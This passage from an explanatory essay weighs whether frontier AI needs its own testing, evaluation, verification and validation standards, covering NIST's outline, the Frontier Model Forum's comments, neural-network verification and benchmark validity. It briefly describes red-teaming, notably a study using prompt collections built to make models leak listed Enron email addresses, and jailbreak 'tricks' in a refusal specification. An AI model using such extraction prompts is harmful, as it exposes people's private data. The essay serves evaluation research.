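# Whether frontier general-purpose AI needs its own testing, evaluation, verification and validation standards

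## The dispute over testing standards for frontier AI

An organisation uses testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to find out how far a product meets its requirements. Medicine, manufacturing and nuclear power have their own versions. The AI field has adopted these terms but uses them inconsistently, and many of its methods are still changing. In July 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, proposed a common framework. Its *Outline* (2025) is a seventeen-page plan for a single standard on TEVV for AI, with terms, processes and basic requirements that would apply in every sector and to every type of AI system.

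The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit whose member firms develop the most capable AI models, commented on NIST's outline on 12 September 2025, the last day for comments that NIST promised to consider for its first full draft. The Forum called the outline a constructive start and asked NIST to add separate guidance for "advanced general-purpose AI", arguing that the capabilities and potential harms of such a model are much harder to specify in advance than those of an ordinary AI product. A general instruction to define requirements and test against them is of little help to testers who do not know what to look for.

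Both sides accept that the most capable models are hard to test. They disagree about whether developers of these models can use the same standard as everyone else or need more detailed instructions of their own.

### What the four words mean

NIST uses one of the four terms in TEVV as a broad category that includes the other three, rather than treating all four as stages of a process.

Evaluation is the broad term for determining, in numbers or words, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria, provided that the evaluator defines and documents both the criteria and the method. For example, an organisation evaluates software vendors when it compares them to find the best one for its needs.

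Testing is a strict method of evaluation in which the tester measures one or more defined characteristics by a specified procedure that someone else could repeat. In one of NIST's examples, the tester gives an AI system the inputs in a fixed dataset and counts how many of its responses match the accepted ones. Interviewing users about whether they find the system helpful would be evaluation but not testing in this sense.

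Verification and validation are kinds of evaluation with different goals. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, as when a software company confirms that the finished product matches what the client ordered. Validation means checking that a system meets the needs of a particular intended use, as when a firm that buys an AI system checks whether it serves the firm's business needs. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international standard that sets the vocabulary of quality management.

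Verifying a system requires only its specification, while validating it also requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the requirements of the organisation that will run it. A system can therefore pass one check and fail the other. Suppose a company builds software to read adults' chest X-rays, and it meets every figure in the specification. If a children's hospital buys the software, it has no reason to trust it, even though the verification was sound.

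Testing can serve either goal, and an evaluator can combine it with looser methods. For example, NIST describes an evaluator who first interviews users to learn what they need and then runs a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) against those needs.

These definitions may be hard to apply to a very flexible model. Verification requires a specification, and validation requires a known use. A developer who releases a model for people to use as they like may have only a partial specification and no single use in mind.

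### An X-ray classifier and a model with tools

Narrow AI is AI built for one defined task. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a machine-learning classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray. The classifier's output is probabilistic and sometimes wrong, but the range of possible inputs and outputs is small, and people understand fairly well what it can do and how it can cause harm. It can miss a case of pneumonia or report one that isn't there. Deciding what to test is therefore, as the Forum puts it, relatively straightforward.

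General-purpose AI can perform many tasks, and its developers did not train it for any one use. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, which is roughly what the Forum means by "advanced". The threshold for frontier AI is disputed. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under a US order of June 2026, the National Security Agency is to set it with a secret benchmark.

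Unlike the X-ray classifier, a frontier language model that can use tools accepts anything a person can type or upload. It can respond with text or take actions, such as searching the web, writing and running a program, or operating other software on a user's behalf. The same model might explain an X-ray report to a patient and then look for security holes in the hospital's network. Nobody can list its possible errors in a line or two, as one can for the classifier.

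The distinction between a model and a system applies to both examples. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, including the tools, the filters that block certain requests or answers, the interface and the people who use it. One frontier model can be part of several systems, such as a coding assistant, a customer-service chatbot and a program for drafting medical notes. The Frontier Model Forum complains that NIST refers to both models and systems without defining either or explaining how TEVV differs between them. Systems usually add safeguards, so they may behave quite differently from the model alone. Some risks also depend on the setting, and evaluators can assess those only in the finished application.

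The complaint is fair about the definitions, but NIST clearly recognises the distinction. In one of its examples, an organisation tries to assess the security of an AI system but examines only the model. Its findings leave out the surrounding infrastructure, so they do not describe the system's security. NIST also observes that knowledge is split along the supply chain. The developer understands the model but rarely sees what resellers and service providers do with it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight.

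### What NIST proposed

The outline follows the usual layout of an international standard. The first two clauses would state the scope and list the other standards on which the text relies. Clause 3 would define terms, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and the validity and reliability of a TEVV method. Clause 4 would explain how the concepts relate, what each kind of evaluation requires, what its limits are and what evaluators should document. Clause 5 would cover how the organisation doing the work sets objectives, makes them measurable, obtains money and staff, and ensures that its assessors are independent. Two appendices would follow, one with worked examples and the other with a catalogue of current methods that NIST calls "necessarily incomplete".

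An organisation following the standard would start from an objective, such as security or privacy. It would consult the people affected, derive requirements from the objective, and work out which requirements it can assess within its technical limits and budget before choosing methods. The standard would guide these choices but leave them to the organisation. NIST does not expect to prescribe particular methods or specify technical details, so the plan does not suggest that there will be a list of required tests or pass marks.

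NIST gives several reasons for staying at this level. The main one is that AI and the methods for evaluating it are changing so fast that detailed rules would be premature. The agency makes a partial exception for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because well-established methods exist there. (This mature area would normally include the X-ray classifier but, for the most part, not the frontier model.) AI systems also differ a great deal and depend heavily on their surroundings, and organisations evaluate them for different purposes, such as finding out whether a product is ready for the market, conforms to a standard or suits a specific need. Finally, NIST intends the document to work alongside present and future international standards on AI testing, which can provide more of the detail.

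This is a reasonable case for a framework, but the text can apply to every type of AI largely because it leaves out the choice of methods, which is where the types differ most. Two organisations could both follow it carefully even if one tested its system rigorously and the other barely tested at all.

NIST does not pretend that large models fit the framework comfortably. In the outline NIST concedes that:

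- formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models;
- evaluation will often reveal tendencies or likelihoods where one would like a definite measure;
- engineers usually manage complexity by testing the parts of a system separately and then together, and this works poorly when the parts behave unpredictably and influence one another;
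- training data may be unavailable to the evaluator, or too extensive to review;
- evaluators can probably never be fully sure of some properties of a system built on a large language model;
- a system that does well in an evaluation may do worse in use, where people interact with it differently.

The agency adds that results go out of date because a system's surroundings change and some systems keep learning. It also warns that as complexity increases, the number of situations worth testing grows explosively, much faster than budgets. The remedies it suggests are general. Evaluators can repeat evaluations at intervals and borrow from psychology, anthropology and other social sciences, which have long studied complicated behaviour, though with some loss of precision. The agency also says evaluators should report both what they could and could not measure, and explain their choices more fully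 than evaluators in other fields need to.

### What the Forum asked for

The Frontier Model Forum endorses several of these concessions and strengthens its argument by admitting that they do not set frontier models apart. The X-ray classifier is also probabilistic, and nobody can formally verify it either. The Forum argues that frontier models differ because their inputs and outputs are much less tightly bounded, and because their capabilities and risks are "far more challenging to specify ex ante" (before anyone has built and examined the model).

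NIST discusses a related problem, that some objectives are hard to measure. An organisation may know that it wants a system to be secure, for example, but cannot easily turn security into a test. The Forum is worried about an earlier step, when a developer may not know which abilities a new model has, and so may not know that there is an objective to set. Better measurement does not solve that problem, because someone must first think to measure the ability.

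The Frontier Model Forum also says the stakes are different, because advanced models may have capabilities in biology and cybersecurity that could lead to large, fast and irreversible harm. Developers have responded with frontier AI frameworks, which are written policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. The Forum wants a standard to take account of the practices that have developed around these policies.

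The Frontier Model Forum asks NIST to highlight the difficulty of specifying capabilities and risks, and to put distinct guidance for advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix to the same document rather than in a separate standard. The appendix would describe practices that matter more for these models than for narrow AI or other general-purpose AI. It would draw on the Forum's technical reports, especially those on capability assessments and third-party assessments. The guidance would be of a kind that "extends, rather than displaces, established standards for testing and evaluation".

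The Forum's proposal falls between a single standard for all AI and a separate one for frontier models. Frontier developers would still use the general definitions and processes, but would find further instructions in an appendix. NIST already plans two appendices, and a third would fit the structure. The main disagreement is over how much detail to include. NIST avoids specific methods on the grounds that they are changing too quickly to standardise, and this reason applies most strongly to the models for which the Forum wants specific guidance. The Forum's letter does not directly answer this point. One possible reply is that practices can be worth writing down before they are settled if someone revises the text often, but international standards are usually revised slowly.

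The Forum is also imprecise about which models it means. Most of its letter refers to "advanced" general-purpose AI, but the passage about extending established standards omits "advanced", and the conclusion refers to "large general-purpose AI systems". These could be three quite different groups, and an appendix would have to specify which one it covers.

The Frontier Model Forum makes four further recommendations. One is clearer treatment of models and systems. Another concerns conformity assessment, the formal demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets a standard's requirements. A developer testing a product to improve it has a different goal from an assessor deciding whether it conforms. The Forum wants NIST to make clear whether the standard will cover the assessor's work. If it does, the Forum says, the guidance should align with that of CASCO, the International Organization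 for Standardization (ISO) committee on conformity assessment.

The third is about marginal risk. The Forum would have evaluators count only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and information, such as instructions found in a library. The last is about expertise. People assessing biological risks, for example, should consult virologists, microbiologists and others with advanced degrees and laboratory experience, because AI researchers may not know which misuse scenarios are technically feasible.

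Of these four, only marginal risk applies mainly to frontier models. A hospital testing the X-ray classifier also needs to know whether it is testing a model or a system, and it needs a radiologist's help. Much of what the Forum wants would fit in the general text, which weakens the case for putting it in an appendix without weakening the case for including it somewhere.

The Forum, one of several organisations that commented on the outline, represents companies whose products the guidance would cover, and it proposes to base that guidance largely on its own publications. Four of the letter's five endnotes cite the Forum's own work, and the other cites METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Given the Forum's interests, the letter is better evidence that frontier models pose a distinct problem than that the developers' present practices solve it. Those interests do not count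 against the comparison with the X-ray classifier, which readers can judge for themselves.

### From outline to international standard

The standard NIST is preparing would be a voluntary consensus standard, which experts with an interest in the subject negotiate in a standards organisation until they broadly agree. No one has to follow it, although a law, a contract or a large customer may later require it. On its project page, NIST describes the process as rigorous and sometimes lengthy. It also reports that people want AI standards quickly and want them to draw on a much wider range of expertise than standards committees usually contain, which are hard demands to satisfy together.

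A "zero draft" is NIST's attempt to do both. The agency writes a thorough draft with public input before the formal negotiation starts, so that the committee has a text to work from. For each topic, NIST releases a short paper or outline, then a full initial draft, then revisions, and finally submits the result to a standards organisation as a proposal.

The TEVV draft goes first to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. The international body is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee for AI standards that apply across sectors. It belongs to JTC 1, a joint technical committee on information technology run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI must decide to propose the draft as a new project, and SC 42 must decide to take it up. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence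 than any typical contributor to a national delegation, and it does not plan to maintain the document.

This limits what either side can win at this stage, because the international committee can cut the appendix if NIST adds it, and a delegation can propose it again if NIST leaves it out. But a committee that starts from a finished draft will probably keep much of its structure, and commenting on the draft takes less effort than arguing for a change in SC 42.

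Progress on the TEVV document has been slow. It was still a "draft outline" when NIST last updated its project page on 30 July 2026, a year after the outline was published. The pilot's other zero draft, on documentation for models and datasets, was further along. NIST released its initial public draft that month, with comments open until 16 September. NIST's page still described the TEVV draft as a general framework that would not focus on specific methods, with no sign that NIST had accepted the Forum's request for detail. The news list of NIST's AI centre also showed no TEVV draft in early December 2026, but NIST uses that list for the centre's own work and might announce a zero draft elsewhere.

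Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that a September 2026 executive order made US agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, for AI without changing the legal definition. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now appears as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to its page, its tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

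The centre has meanwhile begun to write guidance on one of the Forum's subjects. On 24 November it published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have, which is close to the comparison the Forum wanted for marginal risk. NIST is developing this guidance as a publication separate from the TEVV outline.

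## Specifying and verifying what a system should do

A specification states what a system should do, on which inputs and within which limits. The Frontier Model Forum's case for separate guidance depends on how much harder it is to write one for a frontier model than for the X-ray classifier.

### One form, two systems

A usable specification describes the inputs a system accepts, the outputs it may produce, and its operating conditions, such as the place, the equipment and the people nearby. It also sets how much error is acceptable, which requires a way to decide what counts as an error. The numbers for the classifier below are illustrative.

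| Entry | X-ray classifier | Frontier model with tools, before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Report whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia | "Help with writing, analysis and software", which is too vague to verify |
| Inputs | Digital X-rays taken from the front, at least 1,024 pixels on each side | Text, images and files up to a stated length, on any subject |
| People | Patients aged 18 or over with no earlier lung surgery | Anyone with an account, including people who lie about their purpose |
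| Outputs | "Pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or "cannot read", within 30 seconds | Text and calls to listed tools; the effects of those calls are open |
| Operating conditions | Emergency departments where 5–15% of patients X-rayed have pneumonia; a radiologist reads every image within a day | Known for the developer's own chatbot, unknown for other firms' products |
| Right answer | The majority view of three radiologists who have not seen the classifier's output | Clear for some tasks, such as code that must pass given tests; blank for most |
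| Acceptable error | Sensitivity of at least 95%, specificity of at least 90% | Blank, except for tasks that someone has listed |
| Dangerous abilities | None beyond a wrong label | Some subjects, such as biology and hacking; the level of skill is blank |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the classifier clears. A developer can usually raise one by lowering the other, so the specification needs both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have pneumonia. A classifier that just meets the requirements misses five of them and raises 90 false alarms among the other 900. At a second hospital, where only 20 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it misses one and raises 98 false alarms, so about five in six of its alarms are false. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals,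 but the second is outside the operating conditions and might well find the classifier useless.

The developer and a hospital can fill in the whole middle column before anyone trains the classifier. They may still do it badly, for example by forgetting that some departments use portable X-ray machines. But the classifier can only return one of three labels, which limits the consequences of forgetting a requirement.

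Some entries in the right-hand column are also firm. A developer can state the file types, the maximum length and the list of tools, and can set an error limit for a particular task, such as explaining an X-ray report without misstating the findings. But the developer would need thousands of such limits, and users would soon find a task that none of them covered.

The row on dangerous abilities matters most to the Forum's argument. The developer of a classifier decides what it will do and trains it to do that, whereas the developer of a frontier model chooses the data, size and training method, then examines the result to learn what the model can do. Until the developer has examined the model, nobody can say how strong the safeguards need to be against, for example, helping a novice break into a hospital's network. The developer therefore has to test the model before finishing the specification,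 which would normally be written first.

Anthropic, for example, reported that it had not explicitly trained its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws, and that this skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. However, this supports a narrower claim than the Forum's. Developers were already testing models for hacking skill, so they knew what to test for and lacked only the level of skill to expect. The same is true of the biological risks that the Forum names in its letter. A standard could list these known risks now. The abilities that are hard to specify are those nobody has thought of, and it is hard to estimate how many of them matter.

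### Evaluation without a task

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty from a legal and policy perspective. It distinguishes the two kinds of AI by how developers build them. Developers of a task-specific system collect inputs with known correct outputs and train the system to reproduce those outputs. A general-purpose language model learns mainly by predicting missing words in ordinary text, which does not prepare it for any particular use.

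When a developer builds a system for a particular task, evaluation can be *targeted*, meaning that it measures how well the system does that task. The usual method is to test the system on a holdout set of examples with known answers that the developer kept out of training. For the X-ray classifier, these would be new X-rays that radiologists have already labeled. A general-purpose model has no such task, so evaluators pick a broad ability, such as reasoning, and use a set of questions, often multiple-choice, to represent it. Wang and colleagues consider the link between scores on these benchmarks and real work "often quite tenuous", since the questions seldom resemble what people do with the models.

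A specific task also makes an evaluation *well scoped*, because the evaluator knows roughly which inputs will arrive and can cover them. A general-purpose model's behaviour depends on the prompt, any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and the application around it, and an evaluator can try only a few of the combinations.

Finally, an evaluation with a task is *reproducible*, meaning that another evaluator with the same inputs and measures should get the same result. The argument is weakest here, because two laboratories that fix the model version, prompts and settings can repeat a benchmark on a frontier model, apart from some random variation in its answers. Their broader conclusion about what the model can do may not hold, since another laboratory with a better prompt or different tools may find that it can do more. Wang and colleagues document this sensitivity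 to set-up well, but it is mostly a problem with the scope of the conclusion rather than with reproducibility.

Developers now train general-purpose models extensively on programming problems with checkable answers, so programming is a job they built the models to do, and evaluation has more of a target than it once did. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that further training does not make a general-purpose model task-specific, because the model still relies on the broad representation it learned first. That seems right about the model as a whole, but evaluators can still write a well-targeted evaluation of its programming.

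Wang and colleagues' analysis supports the Forum's diagnosis but undermines part of its remedy. They criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". They argue that such harm depends on users, products and organisations, which someone evaluating only the model cannot see. They would generally regulate uses instead, and accept rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort for severe and plausible risks. The Forum wants its appendix for roughly that sort of risk, which narrows the disagreement.

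### Checking requirements and proving properties

To verify the X-ray classifier in NIST's sense, a tester would give it images that three radiologists had already read, count its errors and compare them with the limits of 95% and 90%. The tester would also time the answers and try a few side views to see whether the classifier rejects them. How reliable the counts are depends on how many images the tester uses and how they are chosen.

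Computer scientists often use "verification" to mean formal verification, which for a network is a proof that it has some property on every input in a stated set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give the general form in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and ψ a property of the output. A verifier must show that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X, or find a counterexample, an x in X for which it fails.

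Researchers most often study local robustness. They start from one image that the network classifies correctly. X then contains every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and ψ is the statement that the network still gives the correct class.

No one could try all the images in X, so verifiers calculate with ranges. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and that one layer of a network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the simplest method gives a range from −4 to 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. The wider range is safe because it contains every possible value, but the excess width grows from layer to layer until the verifier can't confirm anything. Better methods track how each quantity depends on the original inputs. If the ranges are still too wide,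 the verifier splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each.

The number of cases a verifier must check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Even for networks of simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, verification is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that, in practice, verifiers often run out of GPU memory.

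An annual competition gives a good idea of what is now possible. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. There were eleven a year later, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The best tool settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems included these:

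| Network | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set rules over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Small sensor errors change the estimate little; a steady shift in the readings moves it the right way |
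| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the class unchanged |
| Classifiers for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the class unchanged |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 leave the class unchanged |

The last row accounts for only 18 of the problems, so it is weak evidence of what is routine at that size. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, appear only in small versions. Their proposers limited them to two or three layers to make verification manageable, and these networks correctly classify only about 60% of a standard set of small photographs.

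Training a network so that its robustness can be proved can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, that classified 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66% of the images. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. A hospital would probably prefer the more accurate classifier without the proof. The verifier is itself a program and may have bugs. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such errors, and they eventually want to require tools to produce proofs of the properties they confirm.

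The Forum's remark that the X-ray classifier "cannot be formally verified" is therefore too broad. A developer might be able to prove that small changes in brightness won't affect its classification of a particular X-ray. But nobody can prove that the classifier detects pneumonia, because nobody has defined pneumonia in terms of pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that formal methods need a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network.

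For language models, the proofs are weaker or cover less. At the scale of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies only one behaviour, closing a quotation mark, on a declared set of inputs. The proof concerns an artifact that the researchers constructed, and they give a counterexample from outside the declared set.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) works with language models of 4 to 70 billion parameters by setting a more modest goal. For one prompt and one automatic check, such as whether the answer contains an address from a list, it calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that the model's answer will pass. The program follows the most probable answers piece by piece and adds up their probabilities. If answers with a total probability of 60% have passed and answers with 15% have failed, the model's chance of passing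 must lie between 60% and 85%, whatever the unexplored answers contain.

These bounds are certain, which is an advance on sampling a few answers that may not be typical. But Wadhwa and colleagues limited the answers to 16 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. A frontier model may write many thousands of tokens while using tools, and the tools' results change what it writes next.

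Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one type of computer. Claude could prove this because a crash has an exact definition. The proofs guarantee nothing about Claude's own behaviour.

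Formal verification may still help with frontier systems, because much of the product around a model is ordinary software. For example, a developer could specify exactly how a program should decide which files the model may open, and perhaps prove the program correct.

### A difference of kind or degree

The Forum stresses that a frontier model's inputs and outputs are loosely bounded, but this alone doesn't make a product impossible to specify. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and programmers can use it for almost anything. Its specification only has to require that the translated program behave as the original does, so it doesn't need a list of uses. Most of what a frontier model does has no comparable rule that connects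 each input with a correct output.

Driving systems fit the Forum's comparison less well. Their purpose is narrow, but they may meet snow over the lane markings, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a sofa on the motorway. Developers can restrict a system to certain roads, speeds and weather (its "operational design domain"), but they still can't list everything that will happen there.

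One small component shows how much the conditions matter. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained on German images to recognise traffic signs. It was right on 96% of German test images, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed the foreign signs that had no German counterpart. The competition's problems for this network concern small pixel changes to three German images, so proving them all would not have revealed the drop in accuracy on Chinese images.

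The X-ray classifier is thus an unusually easy case, and frontier models look less exceptional when compared with driving systems. But the developer of a driving system still has the advantage of knowing which outcomes to count, such as collisions, injuries and traffic offences, even in a situation that nobody foresaw. The developer also knows that the system can only steer, brake and accelerate.

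Some requirements for a frontier model can be just as definite. Suppose a developer wants its model to refuse requests for instructions to make any chemical weapon on a published list. The specification might require the model to refuse at least 99.9% of attempts, across 20 languages and a stated set of tricks for getting round refusals. It might also require the model to answer at least 98% of a set of ordinary chemistry questions, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. These two thresholds correspond to sensitivity and specificity in the classifier's specification.

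Wadhwa and colleagues verified something similar for privacy. They turned "does not leak private data" into a requirement that a model could clearly fail, using a closed list of 3,294 email addresses from the bankrupt energy company Enron and a defined collection of prompts designed to make a model reveal them. For each of five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts would make the model output a listed address more than one time in ten.

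The list and the collection of prompts are both incomplete, because someone may invent a new trick or split a forbidden request into several that look harmless. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so their guarantee is only as reliable as the automatic check. But the X-ray specification also relies on a chosen judge, the majority of three radiologists, which can be wrong too.

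The X-ray classifier and the model with tools therefore seem to differ mostly in degree. Both need a stand-in for the right answer, both may encounter conditions that the developer forgot, and neither comes with a proof that it does its main job. They differ most in what a developer can leave out of the requirements. If the developer forgets a requirement for the classifier, it will mislabel X-rays from some group of patients. For the model with tools, the forgotten requirement may concern a whole type of action that nobody knew it could take. This is close to a difference in kind, though it affects only one part of the specification.

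### Duties that could apply to both

Much of the work of writing a specification could therefore fall under one general standard. Developers of both systems could have to:

- state the intended uses, the excluded ones, and what the system should do with an input outside its limits;
- give each requirement a measure, a threshold and a way of deciding the right answer, before running the tests that will judge it;
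- list the entries they could not fill in, with the reason and a date for trying again;
- name the exact version and settings they checked, and check again after a change;
- state the property, the set of inputs and the network or program covered by any claim of formal proof.

The duty to list blank entries would take the X-ray developer almost no work and a frontier developer a great deal. It fits NIST's view, since NIST accepts in its outline that some objectives can't be made precise enough to verify. Developers could record the blank entries in NIST's templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) asked reviewers how to include descriptions of TEVV in those templates, and a field for "not yet specified" would be a small addition.

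NIST has also drafted *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and noted when announcing it that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between uses. That is a good reason to let the people who know each use set its thresholds, as the hospital does when it chooses 95% sensitivity.

None of these duties covers how to look for an ability that isn't on the list, how long to keep looking, or when to reopen the specification after finding one. Frontier developers need instructions on these points, while the X-ray developer would have little use for them.

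## What a test score shows

A tester usually checks whether a classifier meets a 95% sensitivity requirement by running it on a set of X-rays and counting the cases it detects. A developer does much the same when giving a frontier model several hundred questions and reporting the share it answers correctly. The count describes the items the tester happened to use, but people want to know how the system will perform on patients nobody has X-rayed yet, or requests nobody has typed.

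NIST has drafted guidance on this problem for language models. In January 2026 it asked for comments on the draft, AI 800-2, in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers evaluations in which software scores the answers, and divides them into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

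Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on AI 800-2, still cites the draft. The Network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, completed this guidance in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The list of updates from NIST's AI centre doesn't include a final version, but it also omits the January draft.

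### Choosing the items

Testers first have to decide what the score should measure. Measurement scientists call this the construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the intended construct. The classifier's construct, its sensitivity, is very close to what the tester counts, but a frontier model's construct is often further from what is counted. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of claims about mathematical reasoning that rest on accuracy at answering maths problems.

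*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of benchmarks, lists several ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to, all taken from psychological testing. Suppose a tester tries to measure hacking skill with a multiple-choice quiz on network security. The quiz has face validity because it looks relevant, but its content validity is poor because it leaves out important parts of the skill, such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. To check convergent validity, the tester would see whether models that do well on the quiz also do well on other hacking tests. Discriminant validity requires that quiz scores track scores on unrelated subjects, such as history, less closely than they track scores on other hacking tests. If they don't, the quiz may mostly measure how much a model has read.

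*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* expresses the last two checks in a latent factor model (2026). In its simplest form:

score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *m*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the model's hidden ability, *m*ⱼ is the benchmark's average score, *w*ⱼ is how strongly scores on the benchmark depend on the ability, and *e*ᵢⱼ is error. If several maths benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, one hidden ability should account for most of the correlation between their scores. But the equation doesn't show what that ability is. Models good at maths tend to be good at many other things, so the tester also needs scores from other subjects.

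The same problems can affect the X-ray classifier. If most of the pneumonia cases in the test set came from portable X-ray machines, a classifier could score well by recognising the machine. The classifier is easier to check, though, because the tester knows which label it should return and can compare its results on images from portable and fixed machines.

The items must also be of suitable difficulty. The International Network warns evaluators of frontier models about saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. It also recommends a baseline, such as the score of human experts, since 10% might be a strong result on one test and a poor one on another.

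A further danger is contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions. The developer of the classifier can prevent it with a holdout set. A frontier model's training data may include much of the public web, so its developer may not know which published questions it contains. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. NIST does this in an evaluation programme it announced in 2026, which uses blind test data and accepts any AI model that can meet its technical requirements. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

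### Running and scoring

Someone testing the classifier feeds it an image and reads the label, but someone testing a language model must also choose the prompt's wording, how much randomness to allow in the answers, how long the model may reason, and whether its safeguards are on. The International Network asks evaluators to record these choices and which company runs the model for them. The same model can give materially different results when different companies run it, for example because one has compressed it to save memory. A short trial run can reveal such a difference if the scores are far from the developer's published scores.

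Scoring is simple when each item has a known answer. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge, with a written marking scheme. The judge is itself a classifier, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose it passes 95% of good answers but also 20% of bad ones, and that half of the tested model's answers are good. The measured pass rate will be

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5%

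instead of 50%. Asking more questions will not remove this error. The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people mark a representative sample of the same answers, and can then correct the score: (0.575 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.5.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Some models had solved a task and were confident they had, but the faulty key marked them wrong, which made them look overconfident. Using only tasks with a verified key improved the models' scores for predicting their own success in almost every case.

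### When the model fails the test

Elicitation is the work a tester does to bring out what a model can do, such as writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing more computing time or training the model further. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, but a model may also fail a task that it could do with more elicitation. This is hardly a problem for the classifier, because the hospital will feed it images the same way the tester did, and nobody can get a better reading from it by asking differently.

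A test score depends even on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model solves a hacking task one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 10%. One who allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The higher figure is closer to what a real hacker could achieve, if the hacker can tell which attempt worked. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for a hospital that wants the model to fill in forms unattended.

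It is also possible to elicit too much. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt really gives the right answer half the time. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, purely by luck. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the items into three separate sets:

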